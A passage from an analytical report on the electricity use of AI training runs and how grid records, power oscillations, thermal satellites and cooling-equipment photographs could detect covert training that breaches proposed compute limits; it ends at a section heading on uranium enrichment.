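Published speed-ups from FP4 range from about 1.1 to 2 times, so the B200 run would draw between 24 megawatts at the smallest speed-up and 13 at the largest. Extra training to make up for lost quality reduces the saving. If a run with a speed-up of 1.6 times needs 13 percent more training to match BF16, the site has to draw 19 megawatts to finish within the same 100 days.

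Duration has varied more than any of these factors. Among the models that Epoch AI lists at between 2.7 and 3.9×10²⁴ training FLOP, LG's EXAONE 4.0 drew 0.7 megawatts, DeepSeek-V3 drew 2.7, and a model that ByteDance trained with its MegaScale system drew 9.4. On H100s at 40 percent MFU, EXAONE's power level corresponds to a run of about 170 days and DeepSeek-V3's to about 54. A run of 170 days is long but has a precedent, since EPRI gives 180 days for Falcon-180B. For nearly the same amount of training, the developers' choices of cluster size and schedule changed the power by a factor of up to 14, compared with 3.3 for replacing A100s with B200s.

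### The same number of chips, or the same power supply

If an operator can obtain 30,000 chips of whatever generation is current, higher power per chip increases the load, because the operator no longer buys fewer chips as they get faster. The table shows this case for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, alongside the case of an operator whose site can supply only 40 megawatts.

| Chip and format | Power of 30,000 chips | Run on 30,000 chips | Chips on 40 MW | Run on 40 MW |
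|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 28 MW | 309 days | 42,800 | 217 days |
| H100, BF16 | 44 MW | 98 days | 27,300 | 107 days |
| B200, BF16 | 62 MW | 43 days | 19,500 | 66 days |
| B200, FP4 with a speed-up of 1.6 | 62 MW | 27 days | 19,500 | 41 days |

With 30,000 chips, moving from the A100 to the B200 more than doubles the load but shortens the run from ten months to six weeks, so total electricity falls from 208 to 63 gigawatt-hours. The run would appear as a larger but shorter load in power readings, and as a smaller amount in annual energy totals. Switching the B200s to FP4 shortens the run further and leaves the load unchanged, if the chips draw the same power in both formats.

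This is the only case here in which an individual chip's power rating determines the load. It applies to a buyer who can get a certain number of chips and would rather finish early than leave some unused. It doesn't apply under an agreement that limits hardware in H100-equivalents. Such a limit fixes the total computing speed, so an operator at the limit has to buy fewer chips as they get faster, and its load falls with the energy per FLOP. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kilowatts including cooling, while seven B200s with nearly the same total speed need 14.

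With a fixed power supply, more efficient chips shorten the run but don't change the load. On 40 megawatts, the run takes 217 days with A100s and 66 with B200s. The site may keep drawing that power after the run ends. EPRI expects large clusters to draw power almost continuously, because the chips cost too much to leave idle and owners can give them other work. A site that finishes in 66 days might spend the rest of the year running experiments, answering queries or doing more training, and its annual electricity use would then be the same as with A100s.

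### Frontier runs grow faster than chips improve

Epoch AI found that the power needed to train frontier models grew by a factor of 2.1 a year from 2010 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.2. Training compute grew about fourfold a year. Nearly all of the growth in power came from using more GPUs, as the power draw per GPU rose by only a few percent a year.

By Epoch's figures, training Grok 3 took about 1,100 times as much compute as training GPT-3, which OpenAI released less than five years earlier, but drew only 23 times as much power. Better chips, lower precision and longer runs together account for the difference, a factor of almost 50.

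Epoch AI also estimates that, over ten years, hardware efficiency improved 12-fold, lower precision added a factor of 8, and runs became four times as long. Together, these reduced the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 384, or 1.8 a year. Hardware contributed a factor of 1.28 a year, precision 1.23 and duration 1.15. If compute grew exactly fourfold a year, power would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year without the longer runs, instead of 2.2. The precision gain came mostly from moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and to a lesser extent to 8-bit. Moving from 16 bits to 4 would add another factor of four at most, so precision can't keep contributing at the same rate for long.

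EPRI uses a formula that follows from the identities above:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

With compute growing fourfold a year, runs becoming 26 percent longer and chips 40 percent more efficient, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27, a year, which is close to the observed rate. If runs stopped getting longer, the factor would be 2.9. If compute also grew fivefold a year and chips became only 30 percent more efficient, it would be 3.8.

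#### How much of the growth comes from power per chip

The finding that draw per GPU rose only a few percent a year comes from Epoch data that start in 2010, when chips drew a few hundred watts, and in which the largest runs used H100s or older hardware. Power per chip seems to have risen faster in recent years. Between the announcements of NVIDIA's A100 and B200, chip TDP rose from 400 to 1,000 watts, or 27 percent a year. For the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, Pilz and colleagues found that total power doubled each year while the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6, which implies about 25 percent more power per chip each year.

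The disagreement affects how much of the growth is attributed to more chips and how much to higher power per chip, but not the total, as derived above. If each chip had drawn less power at the same energy per FLOP, it would also have been slower, and the companies would have needed more chips for the same runs.

The leading supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues project that if the trends continue, the leading supercomputer of June 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts.

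| | Colossus, March 2025 | Extrapolation, June 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 2 million | 10× |
| Peak speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2×10²⁰ | 2×10²² | 100× |
| Site power | 300 MW | 9 GW | 30× |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10× |
| Site power per chip | 1.5 kW | 4.5 kW | 3× |
| Site energy per FLOP at peak speed | 1.5 pJ | 0.45 pJ | 0.3× |

Power per chip triples. Total power rises 30-fold even though energy per FLOP falls by 70 percent, because peak speed rises 100-fold. The last three rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

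#### Whether the growth will continue

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the power of the largest training runs will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Their upper rate exceeds the historical one mainly because they expect run length to grow more slowly. EPRI cites an argument that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, since a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms could finish at the same time with a better model. Many runs already take around 100 days, and at 26 percent growth a year they would reach 400 days in six years. EPRI assumes growth of 10 to 20 percent a year instead.

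The forecast also assumes that chip efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year. The upper figure includes a doubling from a switch to 8-bit training within five years. Even with that gain, and with training runs lengthening by 20 percent a year, power would grow by a factor of 2.3.

Limits on power supply may prevent this. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, according to Ostrovsky, who expects developers to train across several connected sites if runs reach 10 gigawatts. EPRI did not model supply limits. It calls the compute trend the main uncertainty, because fourfold growth must slow at some point, almost certainly by the 2030s.

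Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of the largest single site doubles every ten months, or grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, which fits the forecast. However, no publicly known training run has overtaken Grok 4, so the forecast for individual runs has not yet been properly tested. A company may also use a record-size site for several smaller jobs. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned supercomputers were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs of the time required.

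The power needed for a training run of fixed size falls as chips become more efficient. If efficiency at 16 bits keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 to 1.4 a year, a 10²⁶ FLOP run that needs 26 megawatts on B200s would need 5 or 6 megawatts on chips released five years later. Over the same period, the power needed for a frontier run would increase about 50-fold if it grew by a factor of 2.2 a year.

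### What if the operator has older chips?

The savings from Blackwell help only an operator that has Blackwell chips. The example run draws 3.3 times as much power on A100s as on B200s in BF16, and more than five times as much as on B200s in FP4 at a realistic speed-up.

Even large buyers take time to switch to new chips. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the A100, announced in 2020, had become the most common chip by 2023. The H100, announced in 2022, accounted for more than half of total performance by July 2024. If energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 to 1.4 a year, an operator whose chips are two years behind the best needs 1.8 to 2 times as much power for the same run.

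China is the clearest example of a country with restricted access to the best chips. US export controls keep out NVIDIA's leading products, and Pilz and colleagues write that China relies on inferior American chips or domestic ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own Ascend chips and has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch's directory lists Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so the Huawei site would have around 78,000. At 40 percent MFU, it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under six weeks. Limited access to NVIDIA's chips therefore doesn't rule out a large run, but an estimate of the run's power has to start from the energy per FLOP of the chips the site uses.

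Many operators would have a mixture of generations. The power a mixed site needs for a run is the average of what each generation would need alone, weighted by its share of the operations, so the newest chips count most. In a site with equal numbers of A100s and B200s, the B200s do 88 percent of the operations. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 11,300 of each and draw 34 megawatts, compared with 26 for an all-B200 site and 87 for an all-A100 site. These figures ignore the difficulty of dividing a single run among chips of different speeds, which would probably lower the MFU.

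Using older chips delays the decline in power but does not stop it, as long as the operator keeps replacing them. The objection is stronger under an agreement that tracks every new chip from the factory onwards. Untracked chips would then mostly predate the agreement, so the energy per FLOP of a covert run would stay roughly where it was when tracking began, apart from gains from better software. The amount of hardware already untracked would then matter more than the efficiency of next year's chips.

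### What if the savings go into a larger run?

An operator can use the power saved by better chips to train a larger model, in which case the load would be no smaller than before. A100s need 87 megawatts to do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. With the same power and time, about 42,000 B200s could do 3.3×10²⁶ FLOP. With a 1.6-times speed-up from FP4, they could do 5.2×10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training took.

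EPRI's forecast divides compute growth by efficiency growth, which assumes that efficiency gains don't change how fast compute grows. EPRI acknowledges this weakness. A breakthrough in efficiency might speed up compute growth, especially if developers have all the chips they want but not enough power. Lower precision might have the same effect, since it increases the output of each chip as well as the output per watt.

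The history of algorithms supports the objection, since total compute has grown rapidly even though better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. According to EPRI, every large US cloud company announced higher spending on AI after DeepSeek released a strong, cheaply trained model in January 2025. Ostrovsky likewise writes that growth in model size has outweighed the savings from better hardware and software.

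Training compute has grown fairly steadily since 2018, by about fourfold a year, through several chip generations and changes in how developers train models. This suggests that developers don't immediately spend every efficiency gain on larger runs, because compute should then have grown faster whenever a much better chip arrived. One reason, according to EPRI, is that a larger run also needs a larger model, more training data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare. EPRI also notes that companies had firm plans for much larger data centres, which suggests that power was not yet limiting them. However, we can't tell from this trend alone how fast compute would have grown with less efficient chips.

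For a covert operator, whether lower energy per operation offsets higher power per chip depends on the purpose of the run. An operator that wants a model just above the limit has no reason to use the efficiency gains for more compute, so its load falls with each chip generation. A 10²⁴ FLOP run over 100 days on B200s in BF16 already needs only about 0.26 megawatts. An operator that wants to match the best models in the world has to keep up with the frontier, and a run the size of Grok 4 would need 132 megawatts on the same chips and schedule. If the limit stays where it is and current trends continue, the power needed for the smallest violation falls by a factor of 1.34 to 1.4 each year while the power needed for a frontier run rises by a factor of about 2.2, so the ratio between them roughly triples every year.

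## How large a load must be to show on the grid or in thermal images

A data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts is usually recognisable in satellite photographs, mainly by its cooling equipment. Below that size, data centres increasingly resemble hospitals, supermarkets and other ordinary buildings, from above and in electricity records. A 100-day training run of 10²⁴ FLOP draws well under 10 megawatts on any chip from the A100 onwards, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP draws well over. Between about 10²⁵ and 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, whether a run exceeds 10 megawatts depends on the chips and the number format.

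### What utilities can see

Utilities have to plan for their large customers because supply must match demand at every moment. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA write in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) that utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Customers who stray too far from their plan may face penalties or orders to cut back.

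Training is a steady load when averaged over such intervals. The chips run day and night for weeks, while an office's load falls when people go home. Koopmanschap and Barten describe power monitoring as a search through utility records for loads that are high, continuous and flat.

Substations, which lower the voltage of incoming power, are visible from above, and their capacity puts a rough ceiling on a site's load. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* demonstrates this at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two substations. A third was about the same size as the 150-megawatt one, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility's announcements confirmed it. The estimate depended on having a substation of known capacity for comparison.

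Many other businesses have large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten use data centre counts from Pilz and Heim's 2023 survey of the industry.

| Load | Data centres worldwide | Other sites with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| About 1 MW | Not counted separately | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
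| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

Pilz and Heim were 70 percent confident in the first range but thought it was probably too low, because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese sites. The other sites add considerably to the total. In the United States alone, the government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

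A list of steady loads above 10 megawatts would be short enough to check each site against its stated purpose. This becomes impractical at 0.1 megawatts, because such a load would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

### Swings within seconds

The power draw of a large training run varies widely over a few seconds. In each training step, every chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results and update the model. Chips draw close to their full rated power while computing and much less while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026) reports an almost instantaneous drop of 80 percent for an H100.

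Because the chips work in lockstep, their drops in power add up. If 10,000 servers ran unrelated jobs, their fluctuations would mostly cancel out, and the total load would vary by only about a hundredth as much, in percentage terms, as a single server's. Choukse and colleagues report that the swings in a large synchronised run can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. Most of the variation they measured repeats between 0.2 and 3 times a second. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that the same synchronised steps appear at the racks, the substations and the site's grid connection.

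At least one utility has already recorded such a cycle without looking for it. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds, in a year-long synchrophasor record from the utility Dominion. Synchrophasors are grid instruments that take precisely timed measurements many times a second. The cycle came from a workload, but engineers had to work that out after first mistaking it for a stability problem.

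Utilities care about these swings because they can match the natural frequencies of transmission lines and turbine shafts. In January 2019, power swings of about 200 megawatts from a faulty generating unit in Florida caused a spreading oscillation that stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Southern Company now limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and to 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz.

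Only large sites can exceed the first limit. An 80 percent drop in an H100's power cuts the load by 560 watts, or 38 percent of the 1,466 watts that the site draws per chip in the worked example. A site would therefore need to draw at least 26 megawatts for its load to fall by 10 megawatts in each step. A 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s, which draws 0.43 megawatts, would swing by at most 0.16 megawatts, which would be hard to notice on a substation that also supplies a town.

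The swings are easier to use at a site that inspectors already monitor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre whose main workload was either training or answering queries. The training cycle in their simulation repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, but its frequency drifts because each step has to wait for the slowest chip. A test for one fixed frequency loses the drifting signal, so they used a Viterbi tracker, which finds the most likely path of a slowly changing frequency through a recording.

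With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a site that never trained would still produce about three false alarms a day. An inspector would have to combine many recordings before drawing a conclusion.

The result comes from simulated data in which the main workload accounted for 90 percent of the AI equipment's peak power. A meter further up the network would also record other customers' demand, which would dilute the signal. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the method detects a periodic schedule, so other loads with a similar rhythm can trigger it.

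Utilities increasingly require smooth loads, which gives operators their own reason to remove power swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster's load. A flat load therefore does not rule out training, although a regular cycle does suggest it.

### What infrared satellites resolve

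Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because computing hardware gives off so much heat. A site that draws 10 megawatts of electricity gives off almost 10 megawatts of heat, whatever its chips are calculating.

The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company whose satellites resolve details of about 3.5 metres. SatVu (2025) published an image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. The company says the image also shows which parts of the site were running. The example is relevant because AI data centres have the same types of equipment, but this site is very large, and its location and purpose were already known.

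SatVu's coverage has been limited. The European Space Agency (ESA) reports that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023. The Rockdale image was published two years later, so it was probably taken before the failure. HotSat-2 began commercial operations on 29 June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

A pixel 3.5 metres wide covers about 12 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt site has a floor area of roughly 2,000 square metres, which would fill about 160 pixels. That is enough to show a warm building, but a cooling fan several metres wide would cover only a pixel or two.

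It is also difficult to estimate a site's power use from a warm patch. The satellite measures infrared radiation from surfaces, while cooling systems release most of a site's heat as warm air or water vapour. If the whole 2,000 square metres were 10°C warmer than their surroundings, they would radiate about 0.12 megawatts more than surfaces at the surrounding temperature, which is only about 1 percent of the 10 megawatts the site must shed. Sunlight, wind and roofing material also affect surface temperature, so ordinary buildings can look warm.

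Thermal images are therefore more useful for checking whether a known site is running than for measuring its load or finding unknown sites. Ordinary photographs can show that equipment is finished, but not whether it is switched on. Analysts at Epoch AI sometimes use thermal drone images to determine when a data centre starts operating.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Analysts estimate a site's size mostly from ordinary photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better show the individual fans.

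Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The power of the site follows in two steps:

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

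One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and Epoch AI's model uses these to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to 212 megawatts. Epoch AI had a reliable figure for cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power are less certain, and it expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For Colossus, FAS reports a range of 200 to 500 megawatts based on the cooling equipment, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

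Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method also fails for Amazon's standard data centre design, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

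### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so the four site sizes they compare draw about 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 megawatts.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Can observers tell it from ordinary buildings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Yes |
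| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers | No |

The change comes at around 10 megawatts because large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual.

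One-megawatt data centres generally use air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and mid-size offices. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Its outdoor units look like packaged air conditioning, which 43 percent of US commercial buildings have.

Aerial photographs show more detail than satellite images, but they still show only the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace. Seismic, acoustic and electromagnetic sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Chips exchange results over the site's internal network, so the site's internet traffic reveals little to outsiders.

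Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods that fail for different reasons. For example, a building with unremarkable cooling may still have an unusual electricity bill. If photographs ruled out 99 percent of ordinary buildings and power records independently ruled out 99 percent of the rest, one in 10,000 ordinary buildings would remain.

#### The evidence for it

The limit is based mainly on a test of a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

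The test therefore included no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites is also a very small sample. A classifier that finds 40 percent of small sites would still miss all four about one time in eight.

A high detection rate is useful in a search only if the classifier rarely flags ordinary buildings. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search through a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads, perhaps more than the number of real sites.

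Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single public analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but it doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards and the legal and political obstacles to monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if operators deliberately conceal them.

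### Recognising a site and finding one

Clymer's test measured whether a classifier recognises a data centre in an image. Finding an unknown one is harder, and analysts who track data centres usually start from other sources. Epoch AI typically learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases, then uses satellite images and permits to locate and measure them. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by searching the county for freshly cleared land after a newspaper reported data centres there.

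FAS writes that satellite photographs are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Recent images are harder to obtain than old ones, and a site's exterior changes little once it is finished. The FAS study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings that show no clear signs of a data center. Epoch AI says that its database may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. The smallest site that an analyst with public sources and no tip about where to look can find in practice may therefore be closer to 50 or 100 megawatts than to 10.

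Public coverage is incomplete even for large sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the missing capacity is at sites that Epoch has not yet researched or does not aim to include, so the figure does not measure how much an inspectorate could find.

A search can also start before a site draws any power. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman on 15 October 2024. FAS found construction clearings in an image from May 2024, and the outline of the site in a free image, with a resolution of only ten metres, taken the day before the announcement. Construction on this scale takes many months, so observers have repeated chances to notice it, although a cleared plot alone does not show its intended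 use.

Overhead images have already exposed one violation at an AI data center. In April 2025, photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where the company had sought permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The observers knew where to look and what the permits allowed, as inspectors would at a declared site.

#### How large could a hidden project be?

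Chip records give another upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to an owner. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly the most a hidden cluster could contain.

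In one scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, a covert project is about half that size, with around 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. The group thinks observers would very likely detect such a project even without new verification technology, though it is more confident of detection with that technology.

This is a judgement rather than a measured detection rate, but it is compatible with the 10-megawatt limit. Including cooling, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 730 megawatts as H100s or 450 as B200s. If chips keep improving at the current rate, those five years newer than the B200 would still draw about 85 to 105 megawatts for the same computing power. That much computing power could complete 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent MFU. AI Futures' confidence therefore applies to a covert attempt to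 reach or pass today's frontier, not to runs a hundred times smaller.

### Which runs fall near the limit

In the worked example, 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days took 87 megawatts on A100s, 43 on H100s and 26 on B200s in BF16. The table shows how much training could run in the same 100 days below each detection limit. All figures assume 40 percent MFU. The 3-megawatt row allows for the possibility that Clymer's test understates what satellites can detect, and the last two rows are for searches that start without a tip.

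| Detection limit | A100, BF16 | H100, BF16 | B200, BF16 | B200, FP4 with a speed-up of 1.6 | B200, FP4 (nominal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | 3.5×10²⁴ | 7.0×10²⁴ | 1.1×10²⁵ | 1.8×10²⁵ | 4.5×10²⁵ |
| 10 MW | 1.2×10²⁵ | 2.3×10²⁵ | 3.8×10²⁵ | 6.1×10²⁵ | 1.5×10²⁶ |
| 50 MW | 5.8×10²⁵ | 1.2×10²⁶ | 1.9×10²⁶ | 3.0×10²⁶ | 7.6×10²⁶ |
| 100 MW | 1.2×10²⁶ | 2.3×10²⁶ | 3.8×10²⁶ | 6.1×10²⁶ | 1.5×10²⁷ |

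A training run below 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP stays under the 10-megawatt detection limit even on A100s, and a run above 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP exceeds it even on B200s with the full nominal benefit of FP4. Between these two sizes, whether the site is large enough to recognise depends on chip generation and precision. If FP4 gives only its measured speed-up of 1.6 times, the upper size falls to about 6×10²⁵ FLOP.

GPT-4's training, at 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, falls within the band. Over 100 days, it would draw 18 megawatts on A100s, 9 on H100s and 5.5 on B200s in BF16. Moving from A100s to H100s could therefore bring a run of that size below the 10-megawatt limit, but the H100 figure is too close to the limit to be sure, given the uncertainty in both numbers.

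In a 50-day run, the same sites could do half as much training, so the band would extend from about 6×10²⁴ to 7.6×10²⁵ FLOP. The band rises as chips improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 to 1.4 a year, 10 megawatts will support 1.6 to 2.0×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days on chips five years newer than the B200, at the same precision.

None of the four proposed bans falls inside the band. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs less than a megawatt over 100 days on any of these chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs 8.7 megawatts on A100s and 2.6 on B200s. Even before Blackwell, a run just over either limit was too small to stand out.

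Miotti et al. and Aguirre propose banning training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ban threshold proposed, and requiring a licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A run at the ban threshold would draw 264 megawatts on B200s in BF16, or 165 megawatts with a realistic FP4 speed-up, so a violation would be large enough to recognise in either case. Chip efficiency matters most for enforcing the licences, because the runs whose detectability depends on it all fall between the two thresholds.

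### Inferring compute from electricity

Wasil and colleagues describe a direct relationship between energy consumption and operations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Both comparisons require knowing how much energy a unit of output takes.

That assumption is weak for AI training. A site that draws 10 megawatts for 100 days uses 24 gigawatt-hours. The table shows how much training that energy could support, depending on what the observer doesn't know about the site.

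| Unknown to the observer | Possible training | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 30–50%, on H100s in BF16 | 1.7–2.9×10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 |
| Chip, from A100 to B200, all in BF16 | 1.2–3.8×10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 |
| Chip and precision, with a measured FP4 speed-up of 1.6 | 1.2–6.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 5.2 |
| Chip, precision and utilisation, with the same speed-up | 0.9–7.6×10²⁵ FLOP | 8.7 |
| Chip and precision, with the nominal FP4 speed-up | 1.2×10²⁵–1.5×10²⁶ FLOP | 13 |

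Better information about the site narrows the range quickly. Purchase records identifying the chips as H100s would rule out FP4 arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support. A photograph of the cooling equipment would not help in the same way, because it would give another estimate of power rather than of energy per operation.

A site's energy use puts an upper limit on how much training it could have done but no lower limit, because a site that only answered queries could use the same amount of electricity.

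Low electricity use can still rule out a covert run at a site. On B200s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 160 megawatt-hours even at the nominal FP4 speed. A site that used less than that in a year, an average of 18 kilowatts, could not have broken the limit Scher and colleagues proposed with those chips. The energy threshold would have to fall with each more efficient generation, and few sizeable businesses use so little electricity even now.

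In the other direction, only very large readings are informative. A steady 500 megawatts for 100 days would support at least 5.8×10²⁶ FLOP even on A100s, if the site used it all for training. Even if observers knew nothing about the site's chips, they would know it could carry out a run larger than Grok 4's. This supports Wasil and colleagues' expectation that coarse measurements will detect only large violations.

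### Why limits in H100-equivalents drift

Koopmanschap and Barten express their detection limit as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but an observer detects power and the equipment that handles it. The power needed for one H100-equivalent falls as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed and Scher and colleagues define it by 16-bit speed, but a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s under either definition.

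The table below uses rated server power and a PUE of 1.15, as in the worked example. The last row assumes efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 to 1.4 a year.

| Chips | Site power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | Power of 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.0 kW | 3,400 | 30 MW |
| H100 | 1.5 kW | 6,800 | 15 MW |
| B200 | 0.9 kW | 11,100 | 9 MW |
| Five years after the B200 | 0.17–0.21 kW | 48,000–60,000 | 1.7–2.1 MW |

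Assuming one kilowatt per H100-equivalent is reasonable for current hardware because it lies between the H100 and B200 figures. It also fits the large Blackwell sites in Epoch AI's directory, where computing equipment draws 0.81 to 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. But the assumption will soon be out of date as newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. If the smallest site observers can recognise five years after the B200 still draws 10 megawatts, the limit will be about 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

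Legal limits stated in H100-equivalents have the opposite problem, because a site at the limit draws less power as chips become more efficient. Miotti and colleagues would cap processing speed at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site at that cap draws 15 megawatts with H100s, which is enough to recognise, but only 9 megawatts with B200s. Aguirre's cap of about 100,000 leaves more room, since a site at that cap draws 90 megawatts with B200s and would fall below 10 megawatts only with chips six and a half to seven and a half years newer.

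An agreement could instead set its hardware limit in megawatts, which would keep a site at the limit equally visible over time. The computing allowed at each site would then grow by 34 to 40 percent a year. To keep both visibility and computing speed constant, observers would have to lower their detection limit in step with chip improvements, from 10 megawatts to about 2 within five years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 2-megawatt data centre does not need cooling towers and uses the same chillers as a hospital.

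## Uranium enrichment and Bitcoin mining: two earlier cases of falling energy per unit

Governments have tried to monitor uranium enrichment and Bitcoin mining while the energy each used per unit of output fell sharply. In uranium enrichment, the switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity per unit of enrichment work about 50-fold, and thermal satellites could detect a large diffusion plant but not a small centrifuge plant. In Bitcoin mining, new machines became seven times as efficient between 2016 and 2024, yet the network's total electricity use grew more than 20-fold. A weapon takes a fixed amount of enriched uranium, just as reaching a fixed compute limit takes a fixed number of operations. Miners have the same reason to keep growing as frontier developers, because they compete for shares of a prize.

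### The separative work unit

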